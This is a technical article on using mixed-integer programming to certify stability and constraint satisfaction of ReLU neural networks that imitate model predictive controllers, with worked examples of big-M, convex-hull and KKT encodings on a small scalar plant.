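# Certifying neural network controllers that approximate model predictive control: mixed-integer methods and their limits

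## What model predictive control guarantees, and why a network that imitates it does not

A controller that uses model predictive control (MPC) solves an optimization problem at every time step. The problem contains a mathematical model of the plant (the machine or process under control), the limits the plant must stay within, and an objective that penalizes distance from the target and control effort. The solution is a sequence of inputs over a finite horizon. The controller applies only the first input, measures the plant's new state and solves the problem again. Refineries and chemical plants, where hours could pass between decisions, were early users. Engineers now also apply MPC to quadcopters, robots and power converters, some of which need a new input every few microseconds.

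A small processor often cannot solve the MPC problem fast enough. An alternative is to solve it offline for many states and train a neural network to reproduce the answers, since evaluating a network takes only multiplications, additions and a simple nonlinearity. A well-designed MPC comes with proofs that the plant respects its limits and settles at its target, but these proofs apply only to the MPC law, so the same properties must be proved separately for the network. Mixed-integer programming, which is optimization where some variables must be whole numbers, can supply such proofs for networks of moderate size.

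### The optimization problem

The theory is most complete for linear plants, in which the next state x⁺ depends on the current state x and the input u through x⁺ = Ax + Bu, with fixed matrices A and B. Given the current state x, the controller chooses inputs u(0), …, u(N−1) over a horizon of N steps to minimize

ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + … + ℓ(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + V(x(N))

subject to x(0) = x, x(i+1) = Ax(i) + Bu(i), x(i) ∈ X and u(i) ∈ U at each step, and x(N) ∈ T. The stage cost ℓ(x, u) = xᵀQx + uᵀRu penalizes distance from the origin, which stands for the target, and control effort. Linear inequalities define the sets X and U of permitted states and inputs. With a quadratic cost and linear constraints the problem is a convex quadratic program, and under the usual choice of Q and R it has exactly one solution whenever it has any.

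The terminal set T and the terminal cost V stand in for everything that happens after the horizon ends. Without them, a plan that looks cheap over N steps can leave the plant where no permitted input keeps it within its limits at step N + 1. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, use the standard assumption that rules this out. Some linear law u = Kx must keep the state in T once it is there, respect all the limits, and lower V by at least one stage cost per step:

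V((A + BK)x) − V(x) ≤ −ℓ(x, Kx) for every x in T.

The linear-quadratic regulator, the optimal controller for the same plant and cost when there are no limits, supplies both K and V. Existing software can then compute a suitable T.

The scalar plant x⁺ = 1.5x + u, with |x| ≤ 2 and |u| ≤ 1, is small enough to work by hand. With no input, the state grows by half at every step. Suppose the stage cost is x² + 2u². The law u = −x gives x⁺ = 0.5x and respects the input limit when |x| ≤ 1, so the interval |x| ≤ 1 can serve as T. If V is 4x², one step under this law lowers it to x², and the drop of 3x² equals the stage cost x² + 2(−x)².

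With these choices, the MPC law is the same for every horizon N: u = −x where |x| ≤ 1, u = −1 where x > 1, and u = +1 where x < −1. The horizon affects only the set of states from which the problem has a solution. Under u = −1, the distance from x to 2 grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, so the state can reach T within N steps only if |x| ≤ 2 − (2/3)ᴺ. This limit is 1.56 for N = 2 and 1.98 for N = 10. The state x = 2 exceeds the limit for every N, because even u = −1 leaves it at 1.5 · 2 − 1 = 2.

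### Why the optimal cost falls

At state x, the solver finds the optimal inputs u(0), …, u(N−1), with predicted states x(0) = x, x(1), …, x(N) and total cost J*(x). The controller applies u(0). If the plant follows the model exactly, the next state is x(1).

At x(1) the controller must solve a new problem. It can build a valid solution from the old plan by dropping u(0), keeping u(1), …, u(N−1), and appending Kx(N). The retained inputs and their predicted states still satisfy the limits, as they did in the old plan. The appended input is permitted, and it keeps the state in T because x(N) lies in T and the law u = Kx never takes the state out of T. The shifted sequence therefore satisfies every constraint of the new problem. By the same argument, if the problem has a solution at one step, it has one at every later step, a property known as recursive feasibility.

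The shifted sequence saves the first stage cost of the old plan and changes the far end. With x(N+1) = (A + BK)x(N), its cost is

J*(x) − ℓ(x, u(0)) + [V(x(N+1)) − V(x(N)) + ℓ(x(N), Kx(N))].

The assumption on V makes the bracket zero or negative. The shifted sequence is feasible but, as lecture slides from Stanford (2023) note at this point of the proof, not necessarily optimal, and the optimum can only be cheaper. Hence

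J*(x(1)) ≤ J*(x) − ℓ(x, u(0)).

For the small plant with N = 2 and x = 1.5, the optimal inputs are −1 and −1, the predicted states are 1.25 and 0.875, and the cost is 10.875. After one step, the shifted input sequence is −1 and −0.875, with cost 6.625. The decrease of 4.25 equals the stage cost of the step just taken, 1.5² + 2·1².

A Lyapunov function is a positive function of the state that falls at every step of the closed loop (the plant and its controller running together), and it proves that the state converges to the origin. Later slides from Stanford (2026) give a slightly more general form of the theorem, in which the input that keeps the state in T and lowers V need not come from a linear law. By this theorem, the closed loop is stable and converges from every state where the optimization problem has a solution.

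*ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (Li and You, 2026) shows that the optimal cost lies between c₁‖x‖² and c₂‖x‖² and falls by at least c₃‖x‖² per step, so each step removes at least the fraction c₃/c₂ of it. For the small plant near the origin, that fraction is three quarters. For a double integrator (a mass that a force pushes along a line), Li and You computed c₂ = 15.83 and c₃ = 1.000, which guarantees a fall of only about 6% per step and leaves little room for a controller to deviate from the MPC law.

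### Explicit MPC and the appeal of ReLU networks

Before neural networks became popular for avoiding the online solver, control engineers used explicit MPC. At the solution of a quadratic program, some of the inequality constraints hold with equality. As long as the same ones do, the optimal input is a fixed affine function of the state x, a matrix times x plus a constant. The MPC law is therefore piecewise affine, with one formula for each polyhedral region of the state space. Explicit MPC computes all the regions and formulas in advance and stores them. At run time, the controller finds the region that contains the current state and applies its formula.

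The small plant needs three formulas. Larger ones need far more, because every combination of constraints that can hold with equality at some state adds a region. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of constraints, and therefore with the horizon. Li and You counted 115 regions for their double integrator with a horizon of 10. Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, obtained 2,317 for a four-state plant of two masses on springs, with a horizon of only 7. For a plant with twelve states, three inputs and a horizon of 20, Li and You found the explicit law impractical to compute. Search trees make it faster to find the right region, but Karg and Lucia could not compute the trees for horizons of three or more steps.

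A neural network with rectified linear units (ReLU) belongs to the same family of functions. Each of its layers applies an affine map and then replaces every negative entry by zero, max(0, ·). Both operations are piecewise affine, and so is any chain of them. Karg and Lucia proved that the match is complete: some ReLU network reproduces any given linear MPC law exactly, provided that the states and inputs can be rescaled to suitable ranges. Their construction treats each input of the plant separately and writes its law as the difference of two convex piecewise affine functions. A convex function of this kind is the maximum of its affine pieces, and a network one neuron wider than the number of states, with as many layers as there are pieces, can compute that maximum. For the small plant two neurons are enough:

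u = 1 − max(0, x + 1) + max(0, x − 1).

At x = 0 this gives 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, and at x = 2 it gives 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, as the MPC law requires.

The theorem establishes that such a network exists, but the network it constructs gets deeper as the number of pieces grows, so it can be as unwieldy as the explicit law. Training also does not find the exact parameters. In a demonstration on a law with five regions, Karg and Lucia stopped training when the largest error fell below 0.001 and treated the result as exact.

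The practical reason to use a network is that it can approximate the control law with few parameters. Each additional hidden layer can multiply the number of affine pieces but adds only a fixed number of parameters. For layers of ten neurons and a plant with two states, a lower bound that Karg and Lucia cite gives a factor of at least 25 per layer, while each layer adds 110 parameters. For their own network, which has six-neuron layers and controls a plant with four states, the same bound gives a factor of 1, so it does not explain why that network works. They compared two networks with the corresponding explicit laws and ran the networks on a low-cost microcontroller with 32 kB of working memory.

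| | Masses on springs | Inverted pendulum on a cart |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 7 | 10 |
| Regions of the explicit law | 2,317 | 1,638 |
| Memory for the explicit law | 691.9 kB | 444.7 kB |
| Hidden layers × neurons per layer | 6 × 6 | 6 × 10 |
| Memory for the network | 1.93 kB | 4.77 kB |
| Time per evaluation | 1.6 ms | 3.8 ms |
| Average settling time against the exact law | 1.5% longer | 3.8% longer |

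Networks with a single hidden layer and slightly more memory did worse, with settling times 12.5% and 6.0% longer than those of the exact law. In *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, Sosnin and Tsay (2024) say that networks for plants with few states typically have under 100 neurons. Such networks are tiny by machine learning standards, which is one reason exact proofs about them are conceivable.

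### Where the proof breaks

The stability proof assumes that the controller applies u(0), the first input of the optimal plan. If a network applies a different input û, the plant moves to x(1) + B(û − u(0)) instead of the predicted state x(1), where the rest of the old plan starts. If the controller followed that plan anyway, the plant would miss the predicted states by AB(û − u(0)) one step later, by A²B(û − u(0)) after two, and so on, and these gaps grow if the plant is unstable. The shifted sequence may then break a limit or end outside T, so the proof no longer guarantees that the new problem has a solution. Even if it has one, the inequality for the optimal cost gains an extra term, J* at the state the plant reached minus J* at x(1), which can exceed the stage cost.

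The small plant with N = 2 passes through all of these cases at x = 1.5, where the optimal cost is 10.875 and the correct input is −1:

| Input applied | Next state | Optimal cost at the next state |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.25 | 6.625 |
| −0.8 | 1.45 | 9.81 |
| −0.7 | 1.55 | 12.06 |
| −0.6 | 1.65 | the problem has no solution |

With an input of −0.8, the cost still falls, but only by about a quarter of the decrease the proof guarantees for −1. With −0.7, the cost rises. With −0.6, the state leaves the region from which it can reach T in two steps, although it has broken no limit and repeated full inputs would still bring it back. A network may therefore well be safe in places where the proof for the MPC no longer covers it.

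At the edge of the permitted states there is no such slack. At x = 2, only u = −1 keeps the state in bounds. If a network returns −0.95 instead, the next state is 3 − 0.95 = 2.05. Even if the network applies the full −1 from then on, the next states are 2.075 and 2.1125, and the excess over 2 keeps growing by half at every step. No permitted input can reverse this, because above 2 the plant's own growth exceeds the largest permitted input. A single input error of 0.05 at x = 2 therefore puts the state permanently out of bounds.

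MPC tends to operate at its limits because the optimum often lies there. In Li and You's double integrator, the MPC input is at its limit on 72% of the region for which they give guarantees. When the correct input lies on the boundary of U, an arbitrarily small error can push the network's output outside U. Clipping the output prevents this when the limits are simple intervals, and Karg and Lucia clipped it in both of their examples. But clipping does not enforce the state constraints, because an input within its limits, such as −0.95, can still lead to a state that violates them.

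### Average error and the worst state

Training does not rule out these failures. Karg and Lucia, and Sosnin and Tsay, train their networks to minimize the mean squared error over a finite sample of states, and this average can be small even if the error at some states is large enough to cause a constraint violation. For example, a network could match the MPC law of the small plant everywhere except where |x| exceeds 1.9, where its output has magnitude 0.95 instead of 1. On test states drawn uniformly from the permitted interval, its mean squared error is only 0.05 × 0.05² = 0.000125, but every trajectory that starts with |x| above 1.9 ends in a violation.

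The violation can take several steps to appear. From x = 1.91, this network moves the state to 1.915, then 1.9225, and past 2 at the sixth step. The correct input of −1 would have brought the state down to 0.975 in the same six steps. The input error was 0.05 throughout, but feedback through the unstable plant multiplied every earlier error, so the two trajectories ended 1.04 apart. A test that compares inputs state by state measures only the input error and misses this accumulated gap.

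The choice of sample can make the problem worse. Sosnin and Tsay collect their training pairs along trajectories that start at random states and run under the MPC itself. The MPC pulls the plant towards the origin, so the data are probably dense there and sparse at the edges, where the small plant tolerates the least error. The network can also take the plant to states that the MPC would have avoided. Even a large test set can miss the dangerous states: if they make up a thousandth of the region sampled, 1,000 independent random tests have about a 37% chance of missing them all.

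Karg and Lucia's simulations show the gap between average performance and safety on less contrived plants. Their networks had settling times within 4% of the optimum. Yet over 10,000 random starts, the number of runs without a constraint violation under the network was 97.7% of the number under the exact law for the masses, and 95.1% for the pendulum. To quantify the remaining risk, Karg and Lucia fitted an ellipsoid of apparently safe starts for each plant and tested it on fresh simulations. They found, with confidence above 99.9%, that a random start in the ellipsoid avoids violations with a probability of at least 98.5% for the masses and 97.0% for the pendulum. The ellipsoids covered only 70.5% and 53.3% of the starts that are safe under the exact law. Such statistical bounds are useful and require only a simulator, but they don't identify which starts fail, whereas a certificate in the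 strict sense is a proof for every state in a stated set.

### The properties to certify

Constraint satisfaction means that from every initial state in a stated set, all later states lie in X and all inputs lie in U. Whether it holds depends on the set. For the small plant with the defective network above, it holds for all initial states with |x| ≤ 1.9 but not for all those with |x| ≤ 2.

Recursive feasibility is strictly a property of an optimization problem, and a network does not solve one. The corresponding property for a network is invariance, which means that the closed loop never leaves the set of states from which the MPC problem has a solution, or some smaller set inside it, once it starts there. Li and You, for instance, require that the network's input take every state in a sublevel set of the optimal cost (all states whose cost lies below a given value) to a state in the same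 set. If an invariant set lies inside X and the network's inputs stay in U on that set, the constraints hold for all time. Checking one step from every state in the set is therefore enough, and no indefinite simulation is needed.

Asymptotic stability of the origin requires that the state stay within any chosen distance of the origin if it starts close enough, and that it converge to the origin. The usual proof uses a Lyapunov function and an invariant set. Schwan and colleagues point out that even if the optimal cost decreases at every state in some set, the trajectory may leave that set and reach states where no decrease has been shown. They therefore use a sublevel set of the cost that fits inside the original set. They also require the network to output exactly zero at x = 0.

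A trained network rarely meets that last requirement. Suppose a network for the small plant reproduces the MPC law with a constant offset of 0.05, so that u = −x + 0.05 near the origin. The closed loop is then x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.05. Starting at the origin, the state moves to 0.05, 0.075 and 0.0875, and converges to 0.1 instead of the origin. The optimal cost rises from 0 to 0.04 along the way.

Under the network, the state still approaches a small set around the origin and stays in or near it. Li and You proved that, for a sufficiently small uniform error, the size of this set is proportional to the error. On their twelve-state plant, two trained networks that returned about 0.0008 and 0.0011 at the origin settled at distances of 0.0008 and 0.0009 from it. The effect on total cost depended on the starting state. For starts near the boundary of the region they studied, the cost was within 0.01%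 of the MPC's. For starts at a distance of 0.001, it was about 340 and 560 times the MPC's over 1,000 steps, because the remaining offset, which the MPC would have removed, kept adding to the cost.

In the small plant, a bound on the network's error determines how far from the origin the state can safely start and how close to the origin it is sure to end up. If the network's input differs from the MPC's by at most γ at every state, then |x⁺| ≤ 0.5|x| + γ near the origin, and the state approaches the interval |x| ≤ 2γ. Farther out, where the MPC input is at its limit, |x| is sure to shrink only while |x| < 2 − 2γ. For γ = 0.05, every start below 1.9 in magnitude ends up within about 0.1 of the origin, and starts beyond 1.9 have no guarantee. Tube MPC, a robust design that treats such an error as a bounded disturbance, extends this reasoning to larger plants. It requires a bound on the error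 at every state. A finite set of samples cannot provide this bound by itself, but mixed-integer programming can compute it once both the network and the MPC law are written as linear constraints with 0-1 variables.

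## Writing the network and the MPC law as mixed-integer constraints

Certification needs only mixed-integer programs whose integer variables are all binary. Each binary variable indicates whether a neuron is on or off, or whether a constraint in the MPC problem is active or inactive. With linear constraints, the program is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) if the objective is linear and a mixed-integer quadratic program (MIQP) if it is quadratic.

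To certify a property over a set of states, an engineer writes constraints that every state in the set and the controller's response to it satisfy, then maximizes the amount by which the property fails. If the maximum is zero or less, the property holds throughout the set; otherwise, the solution contains a state where it fails. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) puts the search for a Lyapunov function, an invariant region or a maximum approximation error into this form.

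### One neuron

A ReLU neuron computes z = max(0, a), where a = wᵀy + b is its pre-activation and y is the vector of outputs from the previous layer. After training, the weights w and the bias b are constants, and y, a and z are the unknowns. The maximum is piecewise linear, with z = a when the neuron is on and z = 0 when it is off.

Suppose that a always lies between a lower bound L < 0 and an upper bound U > 0. Let s be a 0-1 variable that equals 1 when the neuron is on. In both cases z ≥ a and z ≥ 0. The on case also needs z ≤ a. In the off case z exceeds a by −a, which is at most −L, so adding −L(1 − s) to the right-hand side makes the constraint harmless when s = 0. Likewise, the off case needs z ≤ 0, while in the on case z can be as large as U. The result is the form that Sosnin and Tsay use:

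z ≥ a
z ≤ a − L(1 − s)
0 ≤ z ≤ Us
s ∈ {0, 1}

If s = 1, the first two lines give z = a, and the third then requires a ≥ 0. If s = 0, the third line gives z = 0, the first requires a ≤ 0, and the second reduces to a ≥ L, which always holds. Either way, z = max(0, a). When a is exactly 0, both values of s are possible and give the same output.

This is the big-M formulation, named after the large constant M that traditionally switches such constraints off. Here the constants are −L and U. If L ≥ 0 the neuron is always on, and if U ≤ 0 it is always off. In either case, one equation replaces the four lines, and the neuron needs no 0-1 variable. The simplest way to obtain L and U is interval arithmetic, which adds up the smallest possible contribution of each input to get L and the largest to get U.

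### A network with two neurons

The network

u = 1 − max(0, 2 − max(0, 1 − 1.5x))

has two layers of one neuron each. It computes −1.5x and clips the result to the interval from −1 to 1. This is a more aggressive controller for the small plant x⁺ = 1.5x + u than the MPC law, which clips −x. From any state with |x| ≤ 2/3, it brings the plant to the origin in one step.

For |x| ≤ 2, the first pre-activation, 1 − 1.5x, lies in [−2, 4]. The output z₁ of the first neuron therefore lies in [0, 4], and the second pre-activation, 2 − z₁, lies in [−2, 2]. With these bounds the whole controller becomes:

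z₁ ≥ 1 − 1.5x
z₁ ≤ 1 − 1.5x + 2(1 − s₁)
0 ≤ z₁ ≤ 4s₁
z₂ ≥ 2 − z₁
z₂ ≤ 2 − z₁ + 2(1 − s₂)
0 ≤ z₂ ≤ 2s₂
u = 1 − z₂, −2 ≤ x ≤ 2, s₁, s₂ ∈ {0, 1}

At each of the three states below, only one assignment of s₁ and s₂ satisfies the constraints, and it gives the network's input.

| x | 1 − 1.5x | s₁ | z₁ | 2 − z₁ | s₂ | z₂ | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
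| 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

At x = 0, for example, s₁ = 0 would force z₁ to 0, but the first line requires z₁ ≥ 1.

### Branch and bound

Fixing the 0-1 variables leaves a linear program, which solvers handle quickly. Two neurons allow only four assignments of these variables, so a computer could try them all, but 60 neurons allow 2⁶⁰, more than a billion billion.

Branch and bound avoids checking most combinations of 0-1 values. The solver first lets every 0-1 variable take any value between 0 and 1. This linear relaxation allows every solution the original problem allows, so its maximum is an upper bound on the true maximum. If all the 0-1 variables are whole in the relaxation's solution, the solver has found the optimum. Otherwise it picks a fractional variable and creates two subproblems, fixing the variable at 0 in one and at 1 in the other, and relaxes each to get a new bound.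 The solver discards a branch if its relaxation has no solution, or if its bound is no better than the best whole-valued solution found so far. It stops when the largest remaining bound and the value of the best solution agree to within a tolerance.

For example, the claim that the two-neuron network never makes the small plant overshoot the origin from the left means that x⁺ ≤ 0 whenever −2 ≤ x ≤ 0. To check it, we maximize x⁺ = 1.5x + u over these states.

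1. The relaxation has a maximum of 1. At x = 0 it allows s₁ = 0.5 and z₁ = 2, although the true output of the first neuron is 1. The second neuron can then output 0, which gives u = 1 where the network returns 0.
2. Fixing s₁ = 0 forces 1 − 1.5x ≤ 0, so x would have to be at least 2/3. This branch has no solution.
3. Fixing s₁ = 1 gives z₁ = 1 − 1.5x, and the second neuron must output at least 1 + 1.5x. Hence x⁺ = 1.5x + 1 − z₂ ≤ 0.

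Solving three linear programs proves the claim without branching on s₂. The first gave a bound of 1 because the constants came from the whole interval |x| ≤ 2. For x ≤ 0 alone, the first pre-activation lies in [1, 4], so the neuron is always on and the search needs no branches.

A solver can also stop searching for a certificate before it finds the exact maximum. Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues (2021) explain in *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* that a verification run ends as soon as the upper and lower bounds have the same sign. If the solver runs out of time first, its upper bound is still valid and may prove a weaker property.

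### Mistakes that invalidate a certificate

A constant that is too large loosens the relaxation and slows the search, but the encoding remains exact. A constant that is too small excludes some of the network's real behaviour. If the upper constant of the first neuron were 2 instead of 4, the constraints would imply 1 − 1.5x ≤ 2, which no state below −2/3 satisfies. The solver would report a maximum over the remaining states without any warning and miss a violation at x = −1. Copying a formula from the literature can introduce this error. The condition that Sosnin and Tsay print for the two constants mentions only the minimum of the pre-activation, but the upper constant must be at least its maximum.

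Leaving out a constraint has the opposite effect. The version that Drgoňa and colleagues print lacks z ≥ a, so it also allows a neuron with a positive pre-activation to output 0. At x = −2, the two-neuron network applies u = +1, but this version would also allow z₁ = 0, which gives u = −1 and a next state of −4 instead of −2. Any proof would still be valid, since the program includes all the network's real behaviour, but the solver could report violations that the network never produces.

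A quick test for both kinds of mistake is to fix x at many sampled states. At each state, the program should have a solution, and the smallest and largest values of u it allows should both equal the control input the network computes. This test catches gross errors, but only a derivation of the bounds shows that the constants are valid everywhere.

### Tighter formulations of a neuron

The big-M constraints depend on a neuron's inputs only through their weighted sum. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, show that this loosens the relaxation, using a neuron with two inputs between 0 and 1 and pre-activation y₁ + y₂ − 1.5. At y = (1, 0) the pre-activation is −0.5 and the neuron outputs 0, but the relaxation with s = 0.5 allows an output of 0.25. The tightest convex relaxation allows only 0 there, because (1,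 0) is a corner of the input square and so is not a weighted average of other input points. The gap between the two relaxations can be arbitrarily large. For a neuron that sums ten inputs between −1 and 1, the big-M relaxation allows an output of 5 when the inputs alternate between 1 and −1, although their sum is 0.

The extended formulation removes this gap by splitting the input vector into two copies, y = y⁰ + y¹. The copy y⁰ belongs to the off case and y¹ to the on case. Every entry of y¹ must lie within s times the range of the corresponding input, and every entry of y⁰ within 1 − s times that range. The constraints are then

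wᵀy⁰ + b(1 − s) ≤ 0 and z = wᵀy¹ + bs ≥ 0.

When s is 0 or 1, one copy is zero and the other equals y. When s is fractional, the copies must still add up to y entry by entry. In the two-input example at (1, 0), this requires y¹ = (s, 0), which gives z = −0.5s. Since z cannot be negative, s and z must both be 0.

This formulation describes the convex hull of the neuron, the smallest convex set that contains all its input-output pairs. It adds one continuous variable for each input of each neuron, since the equation y = y⁰ + y¹ makes one of the copies redundant. Sosnin and Tsay's deep networks have four inputs and six hidden layers of ten neurons each. By Anderson and colleagues' count, such a network needs 64 continuous variables up to its last hidden layer with big-M and 604 with the extended formulation. Both use 60 binary variables.

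Anderson and colleagues also eliminated the copies. Their formulation has no extra variables, but it can need an inequality for every subset of the inputs. For the two-input example, one of these is z ≤ y₂ − 0.5s, which excludes the false output of 0.25. A solver can start from big-M and add inequalities as needed, finding the most violated one in time proportional to the number of inputs. On 100 verification problems for a small image classifier, with a limit of 1,800 seconds each, this method took 174 seconds on average. The extended formulation took 890 seconds, and big-M with the solver's standard cuts took 1,233.

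Tsay and colleagues proposed a compromise, the partitioned formulation, which divides a neuron's inputs into P groups and splits only the weighted sum of each group into an on part and an off part. It is as tight as big-M with a single group and gives the convex hull with one group per input. Dividing a group further always tightens the relaxation. In their experiments, grouping inputs with similar weights worked better than grouping them at random.

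| Formulation of a neuron with n inputs | Additional continuous variables | Relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| Big-M | none | weakest |
| Partitioned, P groups | P | in between |
| Extended | n | convex hull |
| Hull without copies | none, but up to 2ⁿ inequalities | convex hull |

A tighter relaxation means fewer branches, but each linear program is larger. Tsay and colleagues measured this trade-off on problems that search for small changes to an image that would make a network favour a wrong label. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained on handwritten digits, the solver finished 38 of 100 problems within an hour with big-M, 59 with two groups and 48 with four. For a network of the same size trained on colour photographs, it finished 62, 69 and 85, and performance declined again from about seven groups. Image classifiers have hundreds or thousands of inputs, so these figures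 are weak evidence about controllers with four states and ten-neuron layers. Sosnin and Tsay used plain big-M to encode the networks in their worst-case error problems.

Even the convex hull of every neuron does not give the convex hull of the network. Both neurons in the running example have a single input, so all four formulations have the same relaxation. That relaxation still allowed x⁺ = 1 where the true maximum was 0, because it constrains each neuron separately and so allows combinations of outputs that the network cannot produce.

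### The MPC law through its optimality conditions

The MPC law is harder to encode because its output is the solution of an optimization problem. If that problem is a convex quadratic program with linear constraints, a point is optimal exactly when it satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, so these conditions can replace the inner minimization as constraints in the mixed-integer program.

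Substituting the plant equations into the MPC problem leaves the stacked inputs v = (u(0), …, u(N−1)) as its only unknowns. Up to a term that does not depend on v, the problem is to minimize ½vᵀHv + xᵀFv subject to Gv ≤ g + Ex. Each inequality i has a multiplier λᵢ, which measures how strongly that limit pushes on the solution. The conditions are:

- Stationarity: Hv + Fᵀx + Gᵀλ = 0.
- Primal feasibility: Gv ≤ g + Ex.
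- Dual feasibility: λ ≥ 0.
- Complementarity: λᵢ(g + Ex − Gv)ᵢ = 0 for every i.

The first three are linear even though the cost is quadratic, because the gradient of a quadratic function is linear. The fourth multiplies two unknowns. It requires that either the multiplier or the slack (the distance to the limit) be zero, so one 0-1 variable δᵢ per inequality can replace it:

λᵢ ≤ Mᵢδᵢ and (g + Ex − Gv)ᵢ ≤ Sᵢ(1 − δᵢ).

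If δᵢ = 1, the limit holds with equality, and if δᵢ = 0, its multiplier is zero. For any state x, the first entry of v is then the MPC input. Sosnin and Tsay note that evaluating the law becomes a feasibility problem, which can be part of a larger program. Each assignment of δ selects the set of limits that hold with equality, so the constraints cover every region of the explicit law without listing them.

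The MPC law of the small plant needs two such variables. With a horizon of 1, the cost is x² + 2u² + 4(1.5x + u)². Dropping the term in x alone and dividing by 12 leaves ½u² + xu. The terminal constraint never changes the input where the MPC problem has a solution, so it can be left out. With λ₁ for the limit u ≤ 1 and λ₂ for −u ≤ 1, the encoding is:

u + x + λ₁ − λ₂ = 0
0 ≤ λ₁ ≤ Mδ₁, 0 ≤ 1 − u ≤ 2(1 − δ₁)
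0 ≤ λ₂ ≤ Mδ₂, 0 ≤ 1 + u ≤ 2(1 − δ₂)

At x = 0.5, only δ₁ = δ₂ = 0 works, which gives u = −0.5. At x = 2, leaving both at 0 would require u = −2, which breaks the limit. The only solution is δ₂ = 1, with u = −1 and λ₂ = 1.

The slack constants are easy to find. In this example 1 − u and 1 + u are at most 2, and in general interval arithmetic or a linear program gives the largest slack over the permitted states and inputs. The multipliers have no limits in the original problem, so their bounds need an argument. If some permitted plan keeps a distance of at least r from every limit, duality implies that the multipliers add up to at most

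(cost of that plan − optimal cost) / r.

For the small plant, u = 0 has cost 0 and is 1 away from both limits. The optimal cost is lowest at |x| = 2, where it is ½ − 2 = −1.5. So M = 1.5 is a valid bound on the multipliers, although the largest multiplier is 1. With M = 0.5, the program would exclude every state with |x| > 1.5.

The estimate fails at the edge of the region where the MPC problem has a solution, because r shrinks to zero there. If the terminal constraint |1.5x + u| ≤ 1 stays in the problem, u = −1 is the only permitted input at x = 4/3. The input limit and the terminal limit then restrict u from opposite sides, and their multipliers can grow together without bound. However, the encoding needs only one valid set of multipliers for each state. On a bounded set of states where the problem has a unique solution, some finite constant is always large enough to allow one. This is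 because multipliers on linearly independent constraints are sufficient, and for each of the finitely many choices of these constraints they are affine functions of x.

Constants larger than necessary loosen the relaxation here too. At x = 0 the MPC input is 0, but the relaxation allows inputs of up to M/(M + 2) in magnitude. This is 0.33 for M = 1, 0.43 for M = 1.5 and 0.98 for M = 100, almost the full range of the input. In Sosnin and Tsay's worst-case error problems, the relaxation had no finite maximum. The MPC law also needs more 0-1 variables than many networks do. Their plant has four states and two inputs, each with an upper and a lower limit, so a horizon of 9 gives 9 × 12 = 108 inequalities, compared with 60 neurons in each of their networks.

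### What can be combined

Drgoňa and colleagues call a function ψ MILP-representable if there is a polyhedron P such that, for every x and u, u = ψ(x) holds exactly when (x, u, p, β) lies in P for some continuous variables p and 0-1 variables β. For the two-neuron network, p = (z₁, z₂) and β = (s₁, s₂).

Compositions of such functions are also MILP-representable. If one set of constraints describes u = ψ(x) and another describes v = φ(u), together they describe v = φ(ψ(x)), with u as a shared variable. A deep network can therefore be encoded layer by layer. Adding x⁺ = 1.5x + u to the constraints of the two-neuron network encodes one step of the closed loop, and a second copy of the constraints that takes x⁺ as its state encodes the next step. If the constraints of the network and of the MPC law share the input x, a solver can compare their outputs over all states at once.

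The same rule covers several components that real controllers contain:

- A saturation layer, which clips the network's output, needs two ReLU neurons for each input. The running example is one.
- A quadratic program can follow the network, for instance to replace its output by the nearest input that satisfies certain linear constraints. Its KKT conditions encode it in the same way as the MPC law.
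- A piecewise affine plant, such as a robot leg with one model in the air and another on the ground, needs a 0-1 variable for each region. These variables add up to 1, and big-M constraints activate the equation of the selected region. If the plant jumps at a boundary, the encoding includes both values there, so a proof covers either.

Smooth nonlinear functions have no exact encoding. Each assignment of the 0-1 variables contributes one polyhedron to the graph, so the graph of a representable function consists of finitely many flat pieces. This rules out exact encodings of networks with hyperbolic tangent or sigmoid activations, and of general nonlinear plants, whose equations contain products of variables or trigonometric functions. The KKT encoding does not extend to nonlinear MPC either, because the KKT conditions are then nonlinear and, for a nonconvex problem, can hold at points that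 are not optimal.

Drgoňa and colleagues note that representable functions can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set as closely as desired. But a proof about an approximation applies to the real system only if the program includes the approximation error. For a pendulum, one could replace the sine with straight segments of width 0.1 radians, which deviate from it by at most 0.1²/8 = 0.00125. Adding a variable between −0.00125 and 0.00125 to this approximation makes the encoding cover the true sine. The proof is then valid but conservative, and each segment adds 0-1 variables.

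### Software

Engineers can use published code instead of writing these constraints by hand. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn released the code behind their stability paper as evanqp (*EPFL Verifier for Approximate Neural Networks and QPs*), a Python package that accepts custom network architectures and MPC formulations. It includes example notebooks and two sets of benchmarks, one for a DC-DC power converter and one for Lipschitz constants, which bound how fast a controller's output can change with the state. Users run the benchmarks with a script, after adjusting its parameters to their hardware, and analyse the results in a notebook. Tsay and colleagues released code for the partitioned formulation and for their ways of choosing the groups.

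## Certifying stability from the worst-case approximation error

Once the network and the MPC law are constraints in the same mixed-integer program, a solver can find the largest difference between their outputs over a set of states. This worst-case error γ matters because a plant under the network behaves exactly like the same plant under the MPC with a disturbance on its input:

x⁺ = Ax + Bû(x) = Ax + Bu(x) + Bw, where w = û(x) − u(x).

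If the MPC law keeps its guarantees under every disturbance of size γ or less, the network has them too. An ordinary MPC has no stated tolerance, so Schwan and colleagues use tube MPC. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose an error budget e, the largest deviation the network may have.
2. Design a tube MPC that tolerates any input disturbance of size e or less.
3. Solve the tube MPC problem at many states and train the network on the answers.
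4. Compute γ by MILP over the states where the tube MPC problem has a solution.
5. Compare γ with e. If γ is smaller, the guarantees of the tube MPC hold for the network.

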